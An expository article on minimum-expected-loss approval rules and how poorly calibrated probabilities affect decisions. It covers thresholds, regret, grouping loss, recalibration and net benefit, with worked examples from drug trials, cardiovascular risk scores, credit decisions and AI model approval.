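# Expected-loss approval rules with poorly calibrated probabilities

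## The approval rule and the probability it uses

A minimum-expected-loss approval rule is a way of deciding whether to release something whose safety is uncertain, such as a drug, a medical device or an AI model. The decision-maker estimates the probability that the candidate is unsafe, assigns a loss to each of the two possible mistakes, and chooses the action with the lower expected loss. This means she approves the candidate when the stated probability that it is unsafe is below a threshold, which depends only on the two losses.

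The probability has to come from outside the rule, perhaps from a statistical model or a panel of experts. The expected-loss calculation works the same way whether or not that probability is accurate.

Abraham Wald, in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), treated a statistical conclusion as a choice among actions, each with a loss attached. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), argued that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency axioms acts as though she held probabilities and maximised expected utility. Economists still work in this tradition. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, applies it to medical decisions that rest on estimated probabilities of illness.

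Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold to medicine in a 1975 article on whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (1999), Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the model's assumptions: the patient has at most one illness, an effective treatment exists, and the cost and benefit of treating are both finite. Doctors can often order a test before deciding, and Pauker and Kassirer added that option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The model then has two thresholds, and testing is the best choice when the probability of disease lies between them. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, derives a comparable middle zone for AI regulation, where the regulator does best to wait and monitor.

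The standard machine learning reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Programmers at the time often built the costs of errors into the training data by duplicating or discarding examples. For the common learning methods he examined, Elkan recommended training on the data as given, then computing the best decision from the estimated probabilities. His advice also applies to approvals, because it lets people who disagree about the costs agree about the probability, or vice versa.

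### The loss table and the threshold

There are two actions, approve and refuse, and two states of the world, safe and unsafe, so there are four possible outcomes. In the simplest version, correct decisions have no loss, a false refusal (refusing a safe candidate) has a loss of 1 unit, and a false approval (approving an unsafe one) has a loss of L units, where L is the loss ratio. The example below uses L = 99.

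| | Candidate is safe | Candidate is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 0 | 99 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the candidate is unsafe. Approving costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is pL. Refusing costs 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 1 − p. Approving is better when

pL < 1 − p, which rearranges to p < 1 / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, t. With L = 99, t is 1/100, so the rule approves when p is below 1%. At p = 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.495 units for approving and 0.995 for refusing. At p = 3%, the expected losses are 2.97 and 0.97, so the rule refuses a candidate that is 97% likely to be safe. Elkan similarly observes that a bank can rationally decline a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate.

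The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. Equal costs give a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 19 gives 5%, and a ratio of 999 gives 0.1%. When L is large, t is close to 1/L, so two people who differ tenfold on how bad a false approval would be will also want thresholds that differ about tenfold. A low threshold also requires a more precise probability. In ordinary speech 0.5% and 2% are both "very unlikely", but in the 99-to-1 example they lead to opposite decisions.

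If a false approval counts as infinitely bad, t falls to zero and only certainty can justify release. Kaivanto finds this in the strictest version of the precautionary principle, which keeps an activity blocked until science shows that the damage will not occur. People who hold that view refuse to trade one kind of harm against another, so the expected-loss rule is of no use to them because it works by making that trade.

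### When correct decisions also have costs

Zeros for correct decisions are a simplification. Approving a safe drug brings a benefit, and refusing an unsafe one may still have used up years of work. Write the losses from approving as A(unsafe) and A(safe), and the losses from refusing as R(unsafe) and R(safe). Comparing expected losses as before gives

t = [R(safe) − A(safe)] / { [R(safe) − A(safe)] + [A(unsafe) − R(unsafe)] }.

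Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, state the equivalent formula in utilities and credit it to Elkan. The threshold is still 1/(1 + L), but L is now how much worse approving is than refusing when the candidate is unsafe, divided by how much worse refusing is than approving when it is safe. Both differences must be positive. If refusing an unsafe candidate were worse than approving it, the best policy would be to approve every candidate, whatever the probability.

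The same formula applies to medical decisions, except that a doctor acts when the probability is above the threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote these utilities for colorectal cancer: −100 for missing a cancer, −11 for catching one, −1 for the risk of bleeding or perforation in a healthy patient, and 0 for leaving a healthy patient alone. Intervening gains 89 units if the patient has cancer and loses 1 if not, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

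The four entries in the cost table must share one baseline. Elkan's example of a table that breaks this rule comes from a well-known data set on German loan applicants. The published table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refused loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant was, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the 5. He is right, and totals computed from the table are wrong. The decisions are still correct, because the difference in cost between lending and refusing is 5 for defaulters and 1 for repayers in both the faulty table and the corrected one, which puts the threshold at 1/6 in both.

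Counting the same benefit twice gives the wrong threshold. Suppose the bank enters a profit of 1 for approving a good loan and also a penalty of 1 for refusing it. The second difference is now 2, and the threshold rises from 17% to 29%. An agency would make the same mistake if it counted a good drug's benefits as a gain from approval and their absence as a loss from refusal.

Costs can also vary from case to case, so a single threshold for all candidates makes sense only where the stakes are similar. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is below about 15%, but the threshold for a $10,000 payment is about 2%.

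### What "unsafe" has to mean

A probability can be right or wrong only about something that eventually happens or does not. Rothblum and Yona use the example of a heart attack within ten years, which has a deadline and which doctors can confirm or rule out. The claim "this drug is dangerous" can't be checked in this way until someone specifies a time period and how to tell whether the claim came true.

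For an AI model, the event could be defined as an outside panel attributing to the model, within twelve months of release, an incident with damage above a stated amount. The period, panel and amount are open to dispute, but without a definition of this kind, a stated probability of 1% can't be checked against an observed frequency. The definition must also describe what would happen if the candidate were released, because the rule needs a probability even for candidates it then refuses.

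The probability that a model is unsafe is easy to confuse with the rate at which a model produces harmful outputs, partly because both are often small percentages. Suppose a hundred models have identical test records. Ninety-nine never give usable instructions for a weapon, and one gives them in response to a tenth of the requests. A model drawn at random from this group has a 1% probability of being unsafe. The average rate of harmful outputs across the group is 0.1%, though none of the models has that rate.

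Confusing the rate of harmful answers with the probability that a candidate is unsafe can also lead someone to approve an unsafe candidate. Suppose a developer has measured, over many millions of responses, that its chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses. If "unsafe" means more than one harmful answer in 100,000, the probability that this chatbot is unsafe is close to 100%. Someone who compared its rate of 0.01% with the 1% threshold would approve it. The rate belongs in the definition of the unsafe state, and the probability describes how sure anyone can be that the candidate is in that state.

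### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

The rule relies on the stated probabilities, and when the outcome can be checked, we can test whether they are calibrated, meaning that they agree with actual frequencies. A forecaster who gives 2% to 1,000 candidates is calibrated at 2% if 20 of them turn out unsafe, but not if 50 do. The calibration curve gives the actual frequency of unsafe cases for each probability she states, so in the second case its value at 2% is 5%.

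Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no decision rule based only on the stated probability has a lower expected loss than the rule that replaces this probability with its value on the calibration curve and then applies the threshold t. For a calibrated forecaster, the replacement changes nothing, so applying t directly to the stated probability is already the best such rule.

The base rate is the share of cases in the relevant population that are unsafe. If 20 cases in 1,000 are unsafe, the base rate is 2%. Discrimination is the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. Statisticians usually measure it by pairing every unsafe case with every safe one and calculating the share of pairs in which the unsafe case has the higher stated probability, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

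Neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. Three forecasters who judge the same 1,000 candidates, 20 of them unsafe, illustrate the difference under the 99-to-1 rule.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Unsafe cases | Decision at t = 1% | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 2% for all 1,000 | 20 | refuse all | 980 |
| Informed | 0.25% for 800, 9% for 200 | 2 and 18 | approve 800, refuse 200 | 380 |
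| Overconfident | 0.25% for 800, 0.9% for 200 | 2 and 18 | approve all | 1,980 |

The constant forecaster always states the base rate. She is perfectly calibrated, since she says 2% and 2% of candidates are unsafe, but she cannot tell one candidate from another, so her discrimination is 0.5. The rule therefore refuses every candidate, and would approve every candidate if the base rate were under 1%. Kaivanto describes the same limit for AI regulation. If the public believes science cannot distinguish dangerous AI from harmless AI, the decision depends only on the expected losses from the two errors.

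The informed forecaster is also calibrated at both of the values she uses, and her discrimination is about 0.86. Her information cuts the loss from 980 to 380. The remaining loss consists of 198 from two false approvals and 182 from false refusals.

The overconfident forecaster sorts the candidates into the same two groups, so her discrimination is also 0.86. But she gives the risky group a probability of 0.9% when the true figure is 9%, which puts the whole group below the threshold. The resulting loss is twice what the agency would have suffered by refusing every candidate. Rothblum and Yona, following the medical literature, call a predictor clinically harmful when it does worse than the better of two policies, treating everyone or treating no one. By that standard this forecaster is harmful, while the constant one is only redundant.

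Counting correct decisions would not have exposed her either. Approving all 1,000 candidates is right 98% of the time. The informed forecaster's decisions are right only 81.6% of the time, but their total loss is less than a fifth as large. Perez-Lebel and colleagues make the general point that neither high accuracy nor a good ranking score guarantees good decisions.

In practice, models often rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. Elkan reports this for naive Bayesian classifiers, simple statistical models that treat each piece of evidence as independent of the rest. Their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, but they mostly rank cases correctly. He suggests finding the cut-off on the model's own scale that corresponds to the true threshold, which works if there are enough known outcomes to locate it.

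Even a calibrated forecaster can misjudge individual candidates, because calibration is a property of groups. Of the 200 candidates given a 9% risk, half might have a true risk of 18% and half no risk. The forecaster would still be calibrated, and the rule would still refuse the 100 harmless candidates. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this variation in true risk among candidates with the same stated probability the grouping loss. Adjusting the stated probabilities alone cannot remove it.

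### A worked approval rule for drugs

The most fully specified rule of this kind is a proposal for drug trials. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what standard of evidence the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would apply if it minimised expected loss to patients. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the inputs in full.

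The trial has two equal groups. One receives the drug, the other a placebo or the existing treatment, and the regulator approves the drug if the difference between the groups exceeds a critical value. In the bad state, the drug does nothing for the disease and has side effects. In the good state, it works, with an effect of one-eighth of a standard deviation. Each state has a prior probability of 50%. Correct decisions cause no loss after the trial.

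Montazerhodjat and Lo base the losses from the two errors on data on the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. The loss from approving a useless drug is 0.07 per patient, the average severity of the adverse effects of medical treatment on a scale where 1 is death. The loss from refusing a drug that works is the severity of the disease it would have treated, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The trial itself also causes losses, because patients in it may be taking a useless drug and everyone outside it waits longer for a good one. They then choose the size of the trial and the critical value together to minimize the expected total loss.

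The rule's answer is a significance level, the chance that a useless drug wins approval. By convention it is 2.5% for every disease. Isakov and colleagues find an optimum of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the convention is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, the optimum is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the conventional trial designs would be optimal only for a disease with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and fewer than 25,000 patients in the country.

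The approval threshold t differs from a significance level, although both are percentages and both are called thresholds. A significance level is the probability of approving a drug if it is useless, while t is the probability that the drug is useless at which approving and refusing have the same expected loss. We can calculate t directly from the inputs. For pancreatic cancer, L is 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1, so t is about 91% and the rule approves the drug unless it is more than 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, L is 1.4 and t is about 42%. Both thresholds are far above the 1% in the 99-to-1 example because refusing a useful drug does more harm relative to approving a useless one.

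A regulator probably wouldn't want to commit to such a table. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a blog post on the FDA's new guidance for Bayesian statistics in drug and vaccine trials, describes an agency that likes to keep discretion over what it approves and companies that badly want predictable rules, because a trial is expensive and can take decades to pay off.

The prior is the least well-supported input. Montazerhodjat and Lo justify 50% by the principle that a trial is ethical only when doctors do not know which group will do better. That principle concerns when to run a trial and is hardly an estimate of how often drugs fail. In their formula the prior odds multiply the cost ratio, so assuming that 80% of candidate drugs are useless has the same effect as cutting the severity of the disease to a quarter. Recalculating the pancreatic cancer case with that assumption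 lowers the optimal significance level from 28% to about 7%, with every cost unchanged.

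## What a wrong probability costs

An error in the stated probability causes harm only when it changes the decision. The loss then depends on how far the actual risk is from the approval threshold, and this distance can be much smaller than the error.

### The regret of a wrong decision

Take all the candidates to which a forecaster gives the same stated probability, and let q be the share of them that turn out unsafe. As before, the expected loss is qL for approving and 1 − q for refusing. Since t = 1/(1 + L), the difference is

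qL − (1 − q) = (1 + L)q − 1 = (1 + L)(q − t).

Regret is the expected loss of the decision taken minus that of the best decision available, so

regret = (1 + L) × |q − t| if the stated probability and q lie on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise.

In the 99-to-1 example, 1 + L is 100 and t is 1%, so each percentage point between q and 1% adds 1 unit of regret, the loss from one false refusal. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the formula for any table of four outcomes, where the denominator of the general threshold formula replaces 1 + L as the multiplier.

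| Stated probability | Actual frequency | Decision | Expected loss | Expected loss of the alternative | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 3% | approve | 2.97 | 0.97 | 2 |
| 3% | 0.5% | refuse | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 60% | refuse | 0.4 | 59.4 | 0 |

The 20% forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points but causes no regret, because the rule refuses the candidate either way. The other two forecasts are each wrong by 2.5 points, but one causes four times as much regret as the other. The stated probability matters only in whether it is above or below the threshold. A forecast of 0.001% instead of 0.5% would still have caused a regret of 2.

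*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) applies the same accounting to language models that predict the results of actions. The model carries out an action if its predicted probability of a hazard is at or below a threshold, and the audit compares this choice with the one the true probability would have led to. The paper concludes that the average error in the probabilities does not determine the regret.

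The regret can't exceed (1 + L) times the error, because when the threshold lies between the stated probability and q, q is closer to the threshold than to the stated probability. If a forecaster is never off by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the regret per candidate is at most 0.1 units when L is 99 and at most 1 unit when L is 999.

The regret from a wrong refusal is at most 100 × 1%, or 1 unit, when the candidate is certain to be safe, while the regret from a wrong approval can reach 99 units, when the candidate is certain to be unsafe. The maximums differ because the probability can be at most one percentage point below the threshold but up to 99 points above it. Mistakes equally far from the threshold have the same regret, so wrongly refusing at 0.5% and wrongly approving at 1.5% both have a regret of 0.5.

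Understating the risk is therefore the more dangerous error for a single candidate, but the small regrets from many wrong refusals can add up to just as much. Refusing 1,000 candidates with an actual risk of 0.1% has a total regret of 900, the same as approving 100 candidates with an actual risk of 10%.

A wrong loss ratio does the same kind of damage as a wrong probability, because it moves the threshold. The rule approves when the odds of being unsafe, p/(1 − p), are below 1/L, so understating L fivefold leads to exactly the same decisions as understating the odds fivefold. Suppose the true ratio is 99 and the agency uses 19. Its threshold is then 5% instead of 1%, so it approves a candidate with a correctly stated risk of 3%, with a regret of 2. Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, point out that a wrong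 threshold can also reverse a comparison between forecasters. In their example, a treatment is so cheap that everyone should have it, but a guideline reserves it for people at high risk. Doctors who follow the guideline then do more good with a model that exaggerates every risk than with an accurate one, because they treat more people.

### One threshold or many

An agency with a single fixed threshold can use a poorly calibrated forecaster, as long as the stated probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold as the true ones. A forecast of 20% for a 60% risk is badly miscalibrated, but it is harmless at a threshold of 1% because both numbers are above it.

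Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance that an approval would be false, but the actual frequency is 60%. If a false refusal has a loss of 1 and a false approval a loss of 1.5, the threshold for refusing is 40%, so a decision-maker who trusts the forecast will approve. Her expected loss is 0.9, against 0.4 for refusing, so her regret is 0.5. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this construction in a proof that whenever a stated probability differs from the actual frequency, a threshold midway between the two produces regret, which means only a fully calibrated forecaster is safe for every threshold.

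The result also holds for more complicated decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states it in terms of swap regret. A decision-maker has swap regret if she could have done better by switching to a different action every time she received a particular forecast. Predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them has swap regret, whatever her possible actions and payoffs.

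Miscalibration can be measured by the losses it causes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes two such measures by Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu. The calibration fixed decision loss is the payoff lost in one specified decision, and the calibration decision loss is the largest payoff lost in any decision whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies a variant that counts only the losses that a chosen family of corrections to the forecasts could have avoided.

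The fixed version is the relevant one for an agency that has already chosen its loss values. The worst-case version suits a forecaster who publishes probabilities for users with different thresholds, but its guarantee is weak when the loss ratio is high. The losses in the 99-to-1 table have to be divided by 99 to fit between 0 and 1, so a calibration decision loss of 0.01 allows a regret of 0.99 units per candidate, almost as much as the loss from refusing a candidate that is certain to be safe.

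### Miscalibration and grouping loss

The regret formula above groups candidates by stated probability and compares the agency's decision with the best decision for each group. It leaves out grouping loss, the spread of true risks within a group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues define true risk as the frequency of bad outcomes among cases with the same recorded features, so it depends on what information is available.

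The total regret can be split into two parts by comparing three agencies that use the same threshold: one applies it to the stated probabilities, one applies it to the values on the calibration curve, and an imaginary one knows every candidate's true risk. Moving from stated to calibrated probabilities removes the calibration regret, and moving from calibrated probabilities to true risks removes the grouping regret. Neither can be negative, and they add up to the total regret.

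The three forecasters who judged 1,000 candidates illustrate both calibration regret and regret from grouping, if we treat the informed forecaster's figures as the true risks. The overconfident forecaster's calibration regret is 8 units for each of the 200 candidates whose 9% risk she put at 0.9%. The total of 1,600 units accounts for the whole difference between her loss and the informed forecaster's. The constant forecaster was calibrated, so all 600 units of her regret come from grouping. The rule refused 800 candidates with a risk of only 0.25%, at a regret of 0.75 units each.

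Grouping loss can also lead to wrong approvals. Suppose a forecaster gives every AI model an agency reviews a 0.9% probability of being unsafe, and 0.9% of them do turn out unsafe. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but half of the models have a true risk of 0.1% and the other half have a true risk of 1.7%. The rule approves every model. Approving a model from the riskier half is a mistake with a regret of 0.7 units, so the average regret across all models is 0.35. The expected loss of approving everything is 0.891 per model, and knowing each model's true risk would remove almost 40% of it.

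The spread of true risks matters only if some risks lie on the other side of the threshold. If half the models had a risk of 0.1% and the other half 0.9%, approving all of them would be right, so the grouping regret would be zero.

In practice, nobody knows the full distribution of true risks, but its variance can be estimated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore ask how small and how large the grouping regret can be for a given variance. Let c be the actual frequency among candidates with the same stated probability, and V the variance of their true risks. The lower bound is

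(1 + L) × max(0, V − V₀), where V₀ = c(t − c) if c is below t, and (1 − c)(c − t) otherwise.

V₀ is the largest variance that is possible with every true risk on the same side of the threshold as the average. If V is greater than V₀, some candidates must be on the wrong side. The upper bound is

½(1 + L) × (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

It rises with the spread and falls as the average moves away from the threshold.

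In the example, each model's true risk is 0.8 percentage points from the average, so V is 0.000064. V₀ is 0.009 × 0.001, or 0.000009. The lower bound on the regret is 0.0055 and the upper bound is 0.353, so the true regret of 0.35 is almost the worst possible. The regret could also equal the lower bound with the same average and variance. This would happen if one model in 18,000 were certain to be unsafe, 89.4% had a risk of exactly 1%, and the rest had no risk.

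Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe the gap between their bounds as "not too large". That is too optimistic at a threshold of 1%, where the upper bound here is 64 times the lower one. Their practical estimate, the midpoint of the bounds, is 0.18, about half the true regret. With a low threshold, an agency needs to know whether the variance comes from many moderately risky candidates or a few disastrous ones, which it can't tell from the variance alone.

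The bounds show that grouping is the larger problem when c is close to the threshold t, and miscalibration is the larger problem when c is far from it. Near t, miscalibration can add only a little regret, because that regret is proportional to the distance between c and t, while even a modest spread of risks within a group puts many candidates on the wrong side of t. Farther away, mistaking a 9% risk for 0.9% adds 8 units of regret per candidate. If the forecaster says 9% and the rule refuses, grouping regret can't exceed 0.91 units per candidate, which happens when 91% of the candidates are certain to be safe and the other 9% are certain to be unsafe.

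### Recalibration

Recalibration means estimating the calibration curve from past cases and replacing each stated probability with the curve's value. It requires cases with known outcomes, which an approval agency may not have.

The most common method is logistic recalibration. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, trace it to a 1958 paper by David Cox. In machine learning, the same form is known as Platt scaling. It uses the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and assumes that

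new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

A statistician finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to the outcomes. Changing a multiplies every candidate's odds by the same factor. Setting b below 1 moves probabilities toward 50%, and setting it above 1 moves them toward 0% or 100%. If a forecaster always states odds that are one-fifth of the true odds, a is the logarithm of 5, about 1.6, and b is 1, so a stated probability of 0.2% becomes about 1%.

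Changing a alone is sometimes enough. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns children with Kawasaki disease, which can cause bulges in the coronary arteries. The developers had given the rare serious cases extra weight in the training data, which Elkan advised against, so the model predicted more than 18 times as many cases as occurred. After they adjusted a, the predicted and observed totals agreed, with a ratio of 1.00. However, there were too few cases to rule out a twofold error in either direction (the confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00), and the model still overstated the highest risks.

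Isotonic regression assumes only that the calibration curve never falls. It sorts past cases by stated probability and finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 cases at each of three stated probabilities, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, of which 8, 4 and 30 respectively turned out unsafe. The first two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both their joint frequency of 0.6%, while the 2% group gets 3%. Isotonic regression can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data than a method that estimates only two numbers.

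An agency can move the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities. If the calibration curve is increasing, the actual frequency equals t at only one stated probability. Candidates with lower stated probabilities have calibrated risks below t, and those with higher ones have calibrated risks above it, so using that stated probability as the cut-off leads to the same decisions as recalibration. For the forecaster who understates the odds fivefold, the cut-off would be 0.2% instead of 1%.

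Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that moving the threshold takes no less work than recalibrating the probabilities, since both require estimating the calibration curve. Moving the threshold also fails if actual risk falls anywhere as stated risk rises. If candidates with a stated risk of 0.5% have an actual risk of 2%, and those with a stated risk of 2% have an actual risk of 0.5%, no threshold on the stated probabilities will approve only the safer group, but a threshold on recalibrated probabilities can. Recalibrated probabilities also remain usable when the losses in the approval rule change, whereas a moved threshold has to be recalculated.

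The threshold also becomes outdated if the forecasting model changes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* uses this to separate two kinds of damage from further training. The audit runs once with the original model's threshold and once with a new threshold chosen for each version of the model. If training has inflated all the probabilities but kept their order, a loss appears only with the old threshold. A loss that remains with the new threshold comes from worse ranking.

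A decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so recalibration needs to be most accurate near the threshold. Mishra and colleagues prove that a risk score does as well as any recalibrated version of itself if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold, provided that actual risk rises with the score. They propose a form of logistic recalibration that gives more weight to cases with event rates near the threshold. They tested it on the American score for ten-year cardiovascular risk, which doctors use to prescribe statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to people whose risk is above 7.5%. In part of a multi-ethnic study population, the estimated results were better with their methods than with ordinary recalibration. However, giving less weight to the other cases leaves less data for estimating a and b, so those estimates are less precise.

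Recalibration and a new threshold both treat all models with the same stated probability alike, so neither can separate the 1.7% models from the 0.1% ones in the earlier example. Separating them requires some other information about the models. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose dividing cases into regions by their features and recalibrating within each region. For instance, if the riskier models were mostly the larger ones, separate calibration curves for large and small models would recover part of the loss.

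### Testing the regret estimates

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their formulas on hate speech detection, where a social network loses reputation if it misses hateful posts and loses users if it removes harmless ones. They took six pretrained language models and 14 data sets and varied the losses assigned to the two errors to produce 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. For each combination, they estimated the calibration regret by dividing the predictions into 15 groups of equal size and comparing the actual frequency of hate speech in each group with the threshold. Then they recalibrated the models with isotonic regression and measured how much the decisions improved.

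The estimated calibration regret correlated strongly with the improvement (r² = 0.88). Some of this agreement is to be expected, because grouping the predictions and isotonic regression are two ways of estimating the same curve. Ordinary calibration errors, which average the gaps between stated probability and actual frequency, correlated very poorly with the improvement. This is expected from the regret formula, since these measures count errors that never change a decision. The poor correlation is the more useful finding, because developers often report ordinary calibration errors as evidence that a model's probabilities are good enough to use.

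The estimates of grouping regret did less well. They predicted the additional improvement from methods that use more than the stated probability, such as retraining the model's last layer, with an r² of about 0.5, compared with 0.1 or less for calibration errors and standard measures of accuracy and ranking. The sum of the two regret estimates predicted the total improvement from retraining with an r² of 0.83. The improvements from retraining were often larger than the estimated grouping regret, which the researchers attribute to their estimator detecting only part of the grouping loss.

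Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods, including more elaborate ones, and was at least ten times as fast as any of them. The methods that also reduce grouping loss did better, but one took about ten million times as much computing time. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore recommend estimating both kinds of regret before deciding whether to retrain a model. All of this evidence comes from one type of task with plentiful labelled examples, and it is unclear how well the regret estimates would work with only a few dozen known outcomes.

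### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers have studied these losses for longer, using a measure called net benefit. A doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold t. Net benefit counts the patients who needed the treatment and got it, subtracts a fraction of those who got it unnecessarily, and divides by the number of patients:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t).

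The fraction t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, is the harm of one unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of one necessary treatment. At a threshold of 20%, it is one-quarter. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the curves for treating everyone and for treating no one, which has a net benefit of zero. The model is worth using at thresholds where its curve is above both.

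For approvals, a different version fits better, because approving resembles leaving a patient untreated. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives it as

(true negatives / n) − (false negatives / n) × (1 − t)/t.

For approvals, net benefit is the share of candidates that are safe and approved, minus L times the share that are unsafe and approved. It equals the loss avoided per candidate compared with refusing every candidate. The informed forecaster has 798 safe approvals and two unsafe ones, so her net benefit is (798 − 2 × 99)/1,000, or 0.6. The constant forecaster's is 0, and the overconfident forecaster's is −1.

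Hoessly also gives exact conditions for a model to be better than treating everyone or no one. Using the model is better than treating no one if the patients it selects for treatment have an actual event rate above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the patients it leaves untreated have an event rate below the threshold. In a data set on seriously ill hospital patients, a model that used only age and blood pressure failed the second condition at thresholds between about 10% and 23%, because the patients it classified as low-risk were too likely to have the event to justify leaving them untreated.

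An agency does better than refusing everyone only if the share of unsafe candidates among those it approves is below t. With a loss ratio of 99, an agency that approves 1,000 candidates and finds that more than ten are unsafe would have done better to refuse them all. This check needs only the outcomes of approved candidates, not an estimated calibration curve. Hoessly warns that observed rates vary by chance. If the underlying rate among approved candidates were 0.7%, more than ten in 1,000 would still turn out unsafe about one time in ten.

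### When miscalibration does active harm

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulations to find out which kinds of miscalibration make a model worse than no model. They generated samples of 500,000 patients in which 1%, 20% or 70% had the disease. Each patient had one measurement, which was higher on average among the sick. Because the researchers knew the distributions, they could calculate every patient's true risk and then distort it. They made the risks too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate, without changing how the patients ranked by risk.

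Every distortion reduced net benefit, but the loss was smaller when the model was good at telling the sick from the healthy, or when the threshold was close to the base rate (the share of patients with the disease). The model sometimes became clinically harmful when it understated risks at a threshold below the base rate, or overstated them at a threshold above it. Risks that were too extreme could do harm at thresholds on either side of the base rate.

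Predicted risks that were too moderate never made a model harmful. As predictions move toward the base rate, more of them fall on the same side of the threshold as the base rate. The doctor therefore comes closer to treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is the better blanket policy. Overly moderate predictions waste information, but they do no worse than that policy.

For approvals, whether understating or overstating risk is more dangerous therefore depends on the base rate. With a threshold of 1%, if 2% of candidates are unsafe, refusing everyone is better than approving everyone, and a forecaster who understates risks, such as the overconfident forecaster, can do worse than refusing everyone. If only 0.1% are unsafe, approving everyone is better, and a forecaster who overstates risks can do worse than that because the agency will refuse safe candidates it would otherwise have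 approved.

Researchers already knew that miscalibration lowers net benefit, because the measure is highest when the predicted risks are the true ones. The simulations also show where the harm is likely to occur, but only for fairly regular distortions. Van Calster and Vickers left open what happens under grouping loss, when the same predicted risk is accurate for some types of patient and wrong for others.

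After chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes in the abdomen, which is pointless if the remaining tissue is benign. Van Calster and Vickers also used the records of 150 patients in Norway to build a model that predicts benign tissue, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. In Norway 52% of patients had benign tissue, compared with only 27% in Indiana. The area under the curve, a measure of discrimination, fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predictions were much too extreme. The model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and again between 65% and 90%.

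After recalibration, the harm disappeared at all thresholds. This somewhat overstates the benefit of recalibration, because the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same Indiana patients. The study still shows that a model can become harmful when doctors move it to another hospital, even though it continues to rank patients fairly well.

### The Framingham score in Britain

The largest practical example is a comparison of two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. One was the Framingham equation from the United States, which Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) had adapted for British doctors, who treated people with a predicted risk of 20% or more. The other was QRISK2, a newer score developed from British patient records. *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012)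 compared them using the records of two million patients from 364 general practices, who had 93,564 heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events.

The NICE version of Framingham overstated men's risk by about five percentage points at almost every age, so a score of 20% meant an actual risk of around 15%. Collins and Altman found that a 20% threshold on Framingham selected about as many men as a 15% threshold on QRISK2, and that the two groups had about as many later events. Framingham at 15% likewise matched QRISK2 at 10%. These matches show, in actual patients, that moving the threshold is equivalent to recalibrating.

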